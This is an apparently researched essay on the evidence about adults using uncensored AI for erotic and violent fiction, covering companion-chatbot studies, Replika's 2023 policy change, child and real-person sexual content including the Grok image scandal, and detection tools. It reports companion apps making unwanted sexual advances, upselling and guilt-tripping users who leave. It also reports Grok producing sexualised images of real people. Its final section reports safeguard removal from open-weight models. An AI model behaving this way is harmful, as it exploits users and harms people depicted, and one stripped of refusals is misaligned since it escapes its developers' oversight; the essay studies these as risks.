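No published trial seems to have compared adults who use an uncensored model to read, write or act out erotic or violent stories with adults who do something else. Most of the evidence comes from companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, whose users range from people in a sexual relationship with a character to people who chat about their day. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* states that no reliable source describes how or why people exchange sexual messages with AI, or what they gain or lose by it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide only some of this information.

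### Reading, writing and roleplay

Gupta and colleagues compare people who ask a model for stories to read with fanfiction readers who search an archive by tag for a particular couple or plot, except that the model lets them request the exact story they want. Roleplayers, unlike novelists, take part in the scene, and its characters speak to them.

Kieserman and colleagues further divide roleplay into intimate roleplay, where the relationship with the character matters most, and narrative exploration, where the setting or plot matters most. The two can overlap.

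How adults use AI fiction matters because the main worry about companion chatbots is attachment, which usually requires a character who responds to the user. A novelist drafting a torture scene has little reason to become attached to the torturer. Nearly all the studies of well-being cover conversation with a chatbot, so their findings apply most to intimate roleplay, less to adventure stories, and hardly at all to reading and writing fiction.

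### Sexual exploration and compulsive use

The case for erotic roleplay is that people can explore an interest without embarrassment or involving anyone else. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) accepts that a chatbot's responsiveness can relieve sexual shame for a time, but warns that the roleplay is less private than it seems. That warning applies much more to online services than to a model running on the user's own computer. The commentary also argues, as psychiatric opinion and not a research finding, that heavy users may lose the patience and skill that human intimacy requires, because a chatbot never requires them to compromise.

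Similarly little data supports the hope that sexual technology improves mental health. Alexandra Marcotte of the Kinsey Institute, who led a survey of more than 8,000 American adults, thinks such technologies "may provide relief for people with mental health struggles", according to ScienceBlog. But the survey covered online sexual behavior generally, and its design could show only that certain behaviors and struggles occur together.

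The most detailed evidence of compulsive use comes from Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts about addictive chatbot use and analysed 334 relevant entries. The main problem was escapist roleplay in 125 entries, where a fictional world crowded out ordinary life, and emotional attachment to a chatbot as if it were a person in another 86. Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55% mentioned constant preoccupation and 32% mentioned conflict with school, work or other duties.

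Sexual content came up in only 23 of the 334 entries, or about 7%. Some of these users said they could get a very specific scenario that no pornography site offered, and some valued feeling wanted by the character. One user, frustrated by Character.AI's filter, moved to an unfiltered service and described developing a compulsive sexual habit there. Another had a character torture them during a 25-minute wait at the doctor's, enjoyed it, then felt sick with guilt and deleted the app.

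These accounts show that compulsive use happens, but they can't show how common it is, because the researchers sought out people who described themselves as addicted. The evidence for escalation is even weaker. Shen and colleagues list tolerance, which means needing more and more of an activity to get the same effect, among the six standard components of behavioral addiction, but it does not appear among the symptoms they tabulated. A few users described moving to less restricted services or stranger scenarios, which could be escalation or could be people finding what they had wanted from the start.

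Accounts of recovery suggest that many roleplayers were attached to the stories. Escapist roleplayers described other outlets or hobbies, such as writing fiction or roleplaying with people, as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries that mentioned them. All three who tried making more human connections said it didn't help, but all four of the people attached to a companion said it did.

Surveys link sexual and romantic use of AI to poorer mental health. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of American adults by Willoughby and colleagues, in which young men were especially likely to use AI for romance or sex. Culture Reframed, a group that campaigns against pornography, adds that users of romantic or sexual chat had more depressive symptoms. Depression could be a result of this use or a reason for it. People in committed relationships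 were also more likely to use these services, contrary to the usual picture of a lonely single user.

A 2026 report by Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, according to Leodex's news summary, *Study*. Frequent users of AI companions reported relationships that were 46% less stable. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults* (2026), one in seven regularly had secret romantic conversations with a chatbot, but Leodex reports that only half of regular users hid any of it. One in seven may therefore be the share who used chatbots this way regularly, whether or not they hid it, and the share who kept a secret may be nearer one in fourteen. The survey can't show that chatbots damaged these relationships, because people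 in failing relationships may turn to chatbots.

The harm is clearer for adults who never asked for sexual content. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed complaints in Replika's user reviews. Of these complaints, 177 (about 22%) described persistent unwanted advances, and another 93 described sexual prompts to buy a subscription. One reviewer wrote that the chatbot began by trying to lure them into a $110 subscription to see its nude pictures. These complaints concern consent and marketing, and they are a reason to let users decide whether a story turns sexual.

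### Comfort and dependence

A lonely person, or one whose disability makes it hard to go out, may value a character who is available at any hour and never gets impatient. Some trauma survivors also describe benefits. One user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues replayed situations that had set off mental health episodes, and called this an important part of recovery because nobody could get hurt. Such testimony is good evidence that some people feel helped, but it can't show how most users are affected. No trial seems to have studied disabled users specifically.

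Surveys of lonely people are fairly encouraging. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among those with few human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest. But the Guangzhou users who depended most on the chatbot were lonelier than other users. None of these findings establishes cause, since people who feel better may be more willing to try a chatbot.

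Trials can give stronger evidence of how chatbots affect the people who use them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned people to use Replika or play word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they discussed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed real Character.AI users for about a year without assigning them to different conditions.

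| Study | Adults and duration | Main result | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, for 21 days | No overall effect on social health or relationships | Yes, for Replika compared with word games |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, for 28 days | Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent | Only for voice and topic, not for time spent |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, for four weeks | More attachment, with no benefit to psychosocial health | Yes, for relationship-seeking behavior |
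| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, of whom 439 returned after a year | Heavier use went with slightly lower well-being | No |

None of these studies was designed to test erotic or violent fiction. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is still informative because it isolates one trait of romantic characters, a warm and personal manner. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and personal confidences. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

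At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern also found in addiction. The result is causal evidence that a chatbot can become harder to give up while becoming less enjoyable, though a 6-point difference is far from addiction, and the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A chatbot playing a lover in a long roleplay also jokes and confides, so it could well have the same effect.

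Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Because participants chose how long to talk, loneliness may have led them to talk longer. They averaged only about five minutes a day, while some of the roleplayers on Reddit described spending entire days on their characters. Participants randomly assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than those free to choose their own.

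In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with friends and family. The measure did not distinguish good effects from bad ones. The trial gave little support to the fear of addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes in its review of the research that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The same review describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used guilt or similar tactics on people who tried to say goodbye. A hobbyist running a model at home has no company trying to keep them subscribed, which removes one of the pressures towards dependence.

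Zhang and colleagues give the longest view. They measure effects in standard deviations, which express how far a person is from the average relative to the usual spread. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being. The loss of well-being by this route is therefore

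0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

There was also a direct link of about 0.06, small enough to be due to chance, which brought the total to roughly 0.08. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, had set 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest.

On these figures, seeing people less explains about a quarter of the link, though the researchers conclude that it is the main explanation. They measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so people could instead have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. Almost 63% of the original participants had dropped out by then. Fewer than 4% of those still using chatbots described the character as a romantic or intimate partner, so the study provides little evidence about erotic roleplay.

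These small averages may hide large benefits or harms for some people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that a chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state its user is already in. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, says dependence has been documented in some groups but not yet measured as an effect on the population. Both papers are compatible with the trials, which tested ordinary adults for a few minutes a day and would probably miss serious harm or great comfort in a small minority.

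### What happened when Replika removed erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide, without warning. Replika's AI companions, which had returned users' advances, now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote that they felt heartbroken and rejected, and the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

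*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. A typical day had 24 positive and 23 negative posts before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts after it. The total number of posts with terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The share of negative posts did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the increase.

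The figures describe people who post on Reddit, and software classified their posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects and found that 34 explicitly described such struggles, 32 of which blamed the change in Replika. That is far fewer than the software's labels implied, but still a substantial number.

De Freitas and colleagues tested causation by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected them. On a 100-point scale of mourning, the first group scored 8 and the second 51. The score for the cold companion fell to 39 when the company also offered to restore the old one. The experiment shows that a change of personality can cause grief, or at least the expectation of it. But participants imagined a companion that had become distant, and losing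 sex with a companion may feel different.

Replika restored erotic roleplay on 24 March for people who had joined before February, though Sex and Psychology reports that long-time users found it more "vanilla" than before. Users reacted similarly, but more mildly, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the old model, and that some of them were mourning a lost friendship or romance.

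Replika users' grief is consistent both with erotic roleplay having meant a lot to them and with dependence, though defenders and critics each treat the affair as proof of their own view. In another survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users rated the grief they would expect to feel at 64 points out of 100 for their companion and 75 for a pet, and few people would conclude from the second figure that pets are harmful. The affair does show that sudden withdrawal does harm of its own, even when the reason for it is good. A regulator or company that wants less sexual content would do less damage by giving notice and letting existing users keep what they have for a time.

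People who run a model themselves are largely safe from this, because the file on their computer doesn't change unless they change it. But moving an existing companion to a self-run model may not help. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes research in which users who had transferred a companion doubted that it was still the same one.

### Depicting cruelty and normalising it

A novelist can describe a murder without approving of it, and a reader may understand a remorseless killer better if the story doesn't make the killer show remorse. Critics usually counter that people who consume a lot of violent or degrading stories come to find such behavior normal. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI fiction, so both sides rely on research into violent games and pornography.

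The strongest evidence against violent games comes from studies that follow players over time. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 of these, with more than 17,000 participants. Young people who played violent games later became slightly more physically aggressive, with an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations after all available controls. The average ages in the studies ranged from 9 to 19, so the finding transfers poorly to adults. *Does Playing Violent Video Games Cause Aggression?* (Kühn et al., 2019) reports a trial in which adults played *Grand Theft Auto V* or the peaceful game *The Sims 3* daily for two months, or played nothing. Their aggression, empathy and sexist attitudes did not change significantly. The groups were small, so the trial is evidence against a large effect but can't rule out one as small as 0.08.

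Research on pornography is divided in much the same way. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used pornography were more likely to have committed sexual aggression, with a stronger link for verbal than physical aggression. Ferguson and Hartley (2022) found no such link for non-violent pornography and a weak one for violent pornography, which they noted could arise because aggressive people choose violent material. No ethics board would allow the trial needed to settle the question, which would have to expose people to violent pornography for months and record whether they committed assaults.

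Pornography is the closer comparison for compulsive use. In *Prevalence of first- and second-wave digisexualities in Germany*, Desbuleux, Desbuleux and Fuss (2025) surveyed German adults about sexual technology. People who used more pornography, conventional or in virtual reality, scored higher on compulsive sexual behavior, according to Culture Reframed's *Prevalence of first and second wave digisexualities in Germany*. Like the surveys of chatbot users, this one measured people at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the use caused the compulsive behavior.

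AI fiction differs from pornography and games in ways that give reason to expect stronger effects. A model responds to the person using it, whereas a film or novel is the same for everyone. A user who writes that he enjoyed a humiliation scene may get a harsher one next, and an agreeable model will seldom suggest stopping. The model can also continue for as long as the user types, while a film ends and a human roleplay partner eventually has to stop. But users can lose interest, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the warm chatbots lost much of their appeal within 20 sessions.

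Other differences make AI fiction look safer. Text has no performers for a producer to coerce or injure, although characters based on real people raise separate problems. A reader also has to imagine the violence that a game or video would show.

The most neglected difference between violent games and AI roleplay is who commits the violence. In *Grand Theft Auto* the player does the killing, so researchers ask whether players become aggressive. In the Character.AI character descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues studied, the character was more often violent towards the user than the reverse. One popular description has a partner who slaps the user and takes out his anger on them, though the two are supposed to love each other. Another character is abusive and unloving until the user wins his love. The worry with stories like these is that users will learn to put up with violence, more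 than that they will commit it, and the research on games doesn't address this.

A user might equally rehearse leaving such a partner, or enjoy the story because a real partner like that would be frightening. Romance readers have long enjoyed dangerous heroes. A good test would be to follow users over time and ask them what they would accept from a real partner, but nobody seems to have done this.

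### Objections that don't rest on harm to the user

Some people would object to this fiction even if every trial came out well, and their arguments need a different kind of answer.

The best-known **feminist objection** is Catharine MacKinnon's *Only Words* (1993), which argues that pornography not only expresses contempt for women but also subordinates them and helps make inequality seem natural. MacKinnon's argument about women hurt in making pornography doesn't apply to text, which has no performers, but the rest of her case does. A female character who can never refuse, whatever the user types, closely fits what MacKinnon opposes. The popular Character.AI descriptions complicate this, because most of the characters are men and the user often has less power. A critic can reply that a story about a possessive man and his devoted partner still repeats the old hierarchy. Feminists who oppose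 censorship, such as Nadine Strossen in *Defending Pornography* (1995), answer that women also want sexual fantasy, and that rules against degrading material tend to suppress women's own writing about sex. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as whether such stories change how men treat women, and partly about whether a fantasy can be degrading if the person it portrays chose it.

**The liberal argument** goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a popular version of it in 2025 when announcing erotica for adults. Nolan quotes him saying that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world". Like Hartford's argument from ownership, the liberal argument is strongest for private fiction, and it doesn't oblige any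 company to supply that fiction. It is weaker where use becomes compulsive, because Mill's case relies on people being able to act on their own judgement, and someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app may not be doing so.

**Religious objections** usually concern what sex is for and what a person becomes by dwelling on certain thoughts. The Catechism of the Catholic Church condemns pornography as an offence against chastity, partly because it immerses people in "the illusion of a fantasy world". That complaint still applies when there are no performers, and a responsive character arguably deepens the illusion. The objection doesn't depend on evidence of harms such as depression or divorce, so a trial that found none would not refute it. But without such evidence, it gives people who don't share the faith little reason to accept a ban.

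Moral beliefs can also affect the evidence about harm. Grubbs and Perry (2019), a review of research on pornography, found that people who use pornography while disapproving of it tend to report more distress and are more likely to consider themselves addicted, even when they use little. Culture Reframed reports that religious Americans in the survey by Willoughby and colleagues were more likely than others to use AI pornography and romantic chat, so some of the depression in that survey could come from people acting against their own beliefs. The distress is real whatever its source, but the source can affect whether someone needs help to stop or help with shame.

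## What happens when the content involves children or real people?

The case for letting adults create dark fiction without interference assumes that it harms nobody else. Hartford's argument from ownership and Mill's principle both weaken once a third person could be harmed, which is why sexual content about children or real people gets separate treatment. Many people who otherwise want few limits accept some on this content, as did the AI Dungeon players who hated the 2021 filter.

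Neither exception has to stop a novelist from writing about abuse. She could reveal that the lighthouse keeper was abused as a boy, and show how it affected him, without writing a sexual scene. Most people want to rule out sexualised depictions of children, not any mention of abuse. Software applies that rule badly, as it did for the player whose character couldn't hug her children.

### Sexual text about children in roleplay

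The most direct evidence comes from an internet scan by the security company UpGuard (2025). It checked whether servers running llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models, leaked their users' text. In March 2025 UpGuard could find about 400 such servers at any one time, and 117 of them let anyone read the prompts, which in roleplay include the story so far.

Most of the 117 were barely in use. Fifty showed the same stock question about physics, and 44 showed no prompt. Three held long erotic roleplays, each running on a different model. The researchers saved the prompts from the two busiest of these three once a minute for 24 hours without sending any messages. After removing duplicates, they had 952 messages, which they sorted into 108 scenarios by comparing the first 100 characters. Five of the scenarios involved children.

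Five of the 108 scenarios is about 4.6%, but this is not a share of users or messages. One person could have been behind all five. Sorting by the first 100 characters would also merge different stories that open with the same standard instructions. The researchers watched these two servers because they were busy with erotic roleplay, so the figure can't be applied to everyone who runs a model at home. The study does show that some people use open-weight models this way. UpGuard notes that the text involved no real children.

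Krebs on Security (2024) quotes a January 2024 Fortune investigation, which found that one chatbot site offered more than 500 sexual roleplay scenarios involving minors and that the number of similar sites was growing. The count does not measure how people used the scenarios. Fortune interviewed 18 developers and founders and concluded that OpenAI had spurred the market for uncensored AI and that Meta's release of Llama then accelerated it.

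### Does such text encourage abuse or replace it?

Critics argue that a person who repeatedly acts out abuse with a model that never refuses may come to see abuse as normal, or use the roleplay to rehearse it. Others argue that some people attracted to children will use fiction instead of harming a child or seeking out images of real abuse.

Neither claim has been tested on text written by language models, and the nearest research concerns images. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011) combined studies of men convicted or investigated for online sexual offences, mostly involving abuse images. About 12% had an official record of physically abusing someone, but in the few studies that asked the men themselves, about 55% admitted to it. The two kinds of offence often go together, but this doesn't show that images caused the abuse, which may have come first. In follow-ups lasting up to six years,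 about 2% were caught committing a new physical offence, though much abuse is never detected.

The evidence usually cited for substitution is Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2011), a study of the Czech Republic. Reports of child sexual abuse fell there after 1989, when pornography became widely available and possessing abuse images was not yet a crime. The researchers rejected the use of real children but suggested that artificial material might serve as a substitute. The national trend is weak evidence for this because communism fell in the same year and much else in the country changed too.

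Both effects could be real, in different people. A trial that gave such text to people attracted to children would be very hard to justify, so better evidence may have to come from following people who already use it. Until then, a developer can reasonably refuse to supply the text even without proof that it causes abuse, because a mistake could seriously harm a child and an accurate filter would have little effect on other users. Punishing someone for a private story needs a stronger justification than refusing to generate it.

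### Written stories, images and identifiable children

The argument from direct harm avoids this dispute because it concerns harm to a child rather than effects on the reader's mind. How far it applies depends on the medium and on whether the child is real.

| | Invented child | Identifiable child |
|---|---|---|
| Text | No child takes part, so the case rests mainly on how people are affected by it or use it | The child can suffer humiliation, threats or harassment if someone shares it |
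| Image | No particular child appears, but the model may have learned from images of real abuse | The child is a victim even if the original photo was innocent |

In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. Investigators can also lose time on realistic fakes, trying to work out whether a child needs rescuing. A written story doesn't create that problem unless someone mistakes it for a true account.

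An abuser might show a real child text about an invented one to make abuse seem normal. This would harm the child directly, whether or not reading the text had changed the abuser.

Lawsuits over AI-generated images show how an identifiable child can be harmed. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), one girl alleges that her stepfather used Grok to turn a single photo of her into more than 7,000 abuse images, which were then shared online. The plaintiffs describe severe distress, humiliation and continuing anxiety. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

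### The Grok scandal

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to edit photos of real women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. The account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on.

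The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of Grok's images | At least 41% | 65% |
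| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The CCDH sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. The Decoder gives the group's total for all Grok images in the period as about 4.6 million, so the estimate for children is

(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The estimate rests on only 101 cases, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, which adds more uncertainty. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photos, the prompts or whether anyone had consented, so some of the adults may have asked for the pictures of themselves. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the result by calling it at least 23,000 images of child sexual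 abuse, because some of the images may not meet a legal definition of that term.

Even a much lower count would be extraordinary, because Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Using Grok took no technical skill, and it published each picture on the same network that the woman, her friends and her employer might use. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under an image of herself.

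X restricted the account's image tool to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. These limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

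Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries have not yet resolved who is to blame. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI has sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make abuse material, while other people are suing xAI, arguing that the company is responsible. Ofcom, the British regulator, narrowed its inquiry in October to X's duties on illegal content and had reached no finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Vergnolle reports that the European Commission's inquiry was also undecided in December, and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

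Grok is a closed model, so the scandal is poor evidence about open-weight models. xAI could change the system at any time, and the fall in images after 8 January shows that a simple restriction worked. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An open-weight model lacks Grok's instant audience, but its developer can't switch off a feature on other people's computers.

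Small websites add to the problem. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six of the women was depicted in, or associated with, deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images live on a site. Others appeared on pages that linked their names to an undressing app, or only in leftover search results. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's new ban on undressing apps to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

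### Does text cause the same injury?

Much less is known about sexual text depicting real people, and nobody seems to have measured how much of it exists. Given a name and a few details, a language model can write an explicit story about a user's colleague. Fans wrote such stories about celebrities long before AI, so models mainly make them faster to produce and make an obscure person as easy to write about as a pop star.

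An image usually does more damage than a story because it looks like evidence. Someone who sees a realistic picture of a woman may believe it, and someone who knows it is fake has still seen what looks like her body. A story is easier to recognise as invention. The difference shrinks when the text imitates a record, such as a leaked chat or a confession, or when someone sends it to the woman herself. The text can then damage her reputation or serve as harassment, much as a picture would.

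Private text is the hardest case to judge. A defender can say that a story no one else reads is a written fantasy, and that nobody needs permission to fantasise. A critic can reply that using a real woman as a sexual character wrongs her even if she never finds out, as secretly reading her diary would. The comparison is imperfect, because the fantasy is made up and reveals nothing true about her. But a written fantasy can leak. The people whose roleplays UpGuard read presumably thought nobody was watching, and a story that names a colleague could reach her through the same kind of mistake. Changing the name and identifying details removes most of this risk and barely affects the fiction.

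### Prevention and its limits offline

Developers can start by filtering the training data. OpenAI writes in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it removes child sexual abuse material from that data, and blocks and reports attempts to upload it. Filtering can stop a model from copying abusive text, but the model may still be able to produce its own by combining what it learned about children from school stories with what it learned about sex from adult novels. Removing all sexual writing would reduce that risk, but it would also make the model useless for adult fiction.

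Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can reintroduce what the developer removed. This can happen by accident. Latitude found unsafe material in its own fine-tuning data, so people who make roleplay models also need to check their datasets. The lawsuit described by SC Media raises a related complaint about the image model Stable Diffusion, alleging that its developer, Stability AI, released it without adequate safeguards, that others could bypass its existing safeguards, and that the company weakened later protections after users complained.

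Detection tools look for material that gets past these measures. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains the two main types. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it misses new ones. A classifier estimates how likely an image is to show abuse, even if the image is new.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a free image classifier of this kind, which also signals whether an image may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If so, an image flagged by the new classifier is about 1.9 times (1 / 0.52) as likely to be abusive as one flagged by the existing tool. Two early partners also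 reported results. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and SafetyKit said the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

ROOST credits OpenAI with disclosing the classifier's weak points, which include images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups. OpenAI also warns that accuracy in a test can differ greatly from accuracy in use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If half the test images are abusive, more than 99% of its flags will be correct. If only 100 in a million uploads are abusive, it will flag 90 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags will be correct. This is one reason organisations need people to review the flags, and OpenAI requires applicants to have a way to review and report what the classifier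 finds.

These tools don't work on written roleplay, because the classifier reads only images and a new story's fingerprint won't match any on file. For text, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes an open-weight model that checks messages or whole chats against a policy the developer supplies. The operator of a roleplay site could use it to look for sexual scenes involving minors without blocking every mention of a child. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. The model can also run on a home computer, but a person who wants the forbidden text won't install it.

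The November release also added warnings to ChatGPT. When a user tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI then deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. After repeated attempts, it can close the account permanently or report the user to the authorities. Some evidence supports this approach. In 2024 Joel Scanlan, a researcher who advised OpenAI, and colleagues evaluated a warning and a chatbot shown to people who searched for abuse material on Pornhub in Britain, and found that such searches fell. The evaluation covered only one site, so some people may have searched elsewhere.

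In the foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), two officials argue for layers of defence: detection, refusals, human oversight and constant adaptation. An offline model can lose nearly all of them. There is no account to suspend and no reviewer to check flagged content, and the model's owner can remove the refusals. A chat program could include a filter, but anyone can delete it if the program's code is public. Monitoring people's computers directly would close this gap, but it would take away the privacy that attracts novelists and other users to local models.

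Offering help is the only measure that doesn't require monitoring users. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that advised OpenAI, runs an anonymous helpline called Stop It Now for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behavior towards children. Makers of roleplay programs could show the helpline's details without recording what users write.

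## Does a model unlocked for fiction also help with real crimes, and can the two be separated?

Suppose a lighthouse keeper in a story poisons his brother. The scene needs the keeper's calm as he pours the tea, and perhaps a symptom that the doctor misreads, but it doesn't need a poison that would really work. An uncensored model will usually write the scene, but it may also answer someone who wants to poison a real person.

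### How much more do uncensored models answer?

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face up to September 2025 for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. The search found 8,608 repositories, the folders where the site stores models. There must be fewer distinct models, because many repositories hold an existing model repackaged for home computers, and one account held 1,593 repositories. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count may include models whose safeguards nobody had weakened. The repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38 million for one popular Qwen model.

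Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, and used GPT-5 to classify the replies. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. A two-page correction that Sokhansanj published in January 2026 may change the exact percentages, but only a very large revision would close a gap of 60 points.

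The averages combine different models and different kinds of request. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. At least 14 of the 50 requests test Chinese rules, and one of these asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Writing that poem would not help anyone commit a crime in most countries. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people by email, is more relevant here. It rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, although that result is based on a small number of requests.

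Developers can't currently prevent people from altering open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that an international team tested 21 leading open-weight models and altered all of them despite their built-in safeguards.

### Willing answers and correct ones

Sokhansanj's test used GPT-5 to grade whether a model had answered the request, not whether the answer would work. A confident reply that names a harmless plant as a deadly poison would therefore count as compliance.

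*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the AI security group FAR.AI, measures a model's willingness to comply separately from its knowledge. Larger Llama 3 models answered more multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry correctly than smaller ones, and they kept this knowledge after the researchers removed their safeguards. Sokhansanj found no systematic link between a model's size and its willingness to comply. The most common size among the uncensored models was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home graphics card. A typical uncensored model is therefore probably as willing as a much larger one but more often wrong. This is somewhat reassuring for now, though small models keep improving. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than giving instructions that someone could follow.

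Neither study tests whether the answers help people more than a web search would. To find out, researchers would have to give one group an uncensored model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each got on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that removes refusals, told NPR in the May 2026 report published by WNYC that a model is an information system much like a search engine, and that people use it for crimes because it is a tool.

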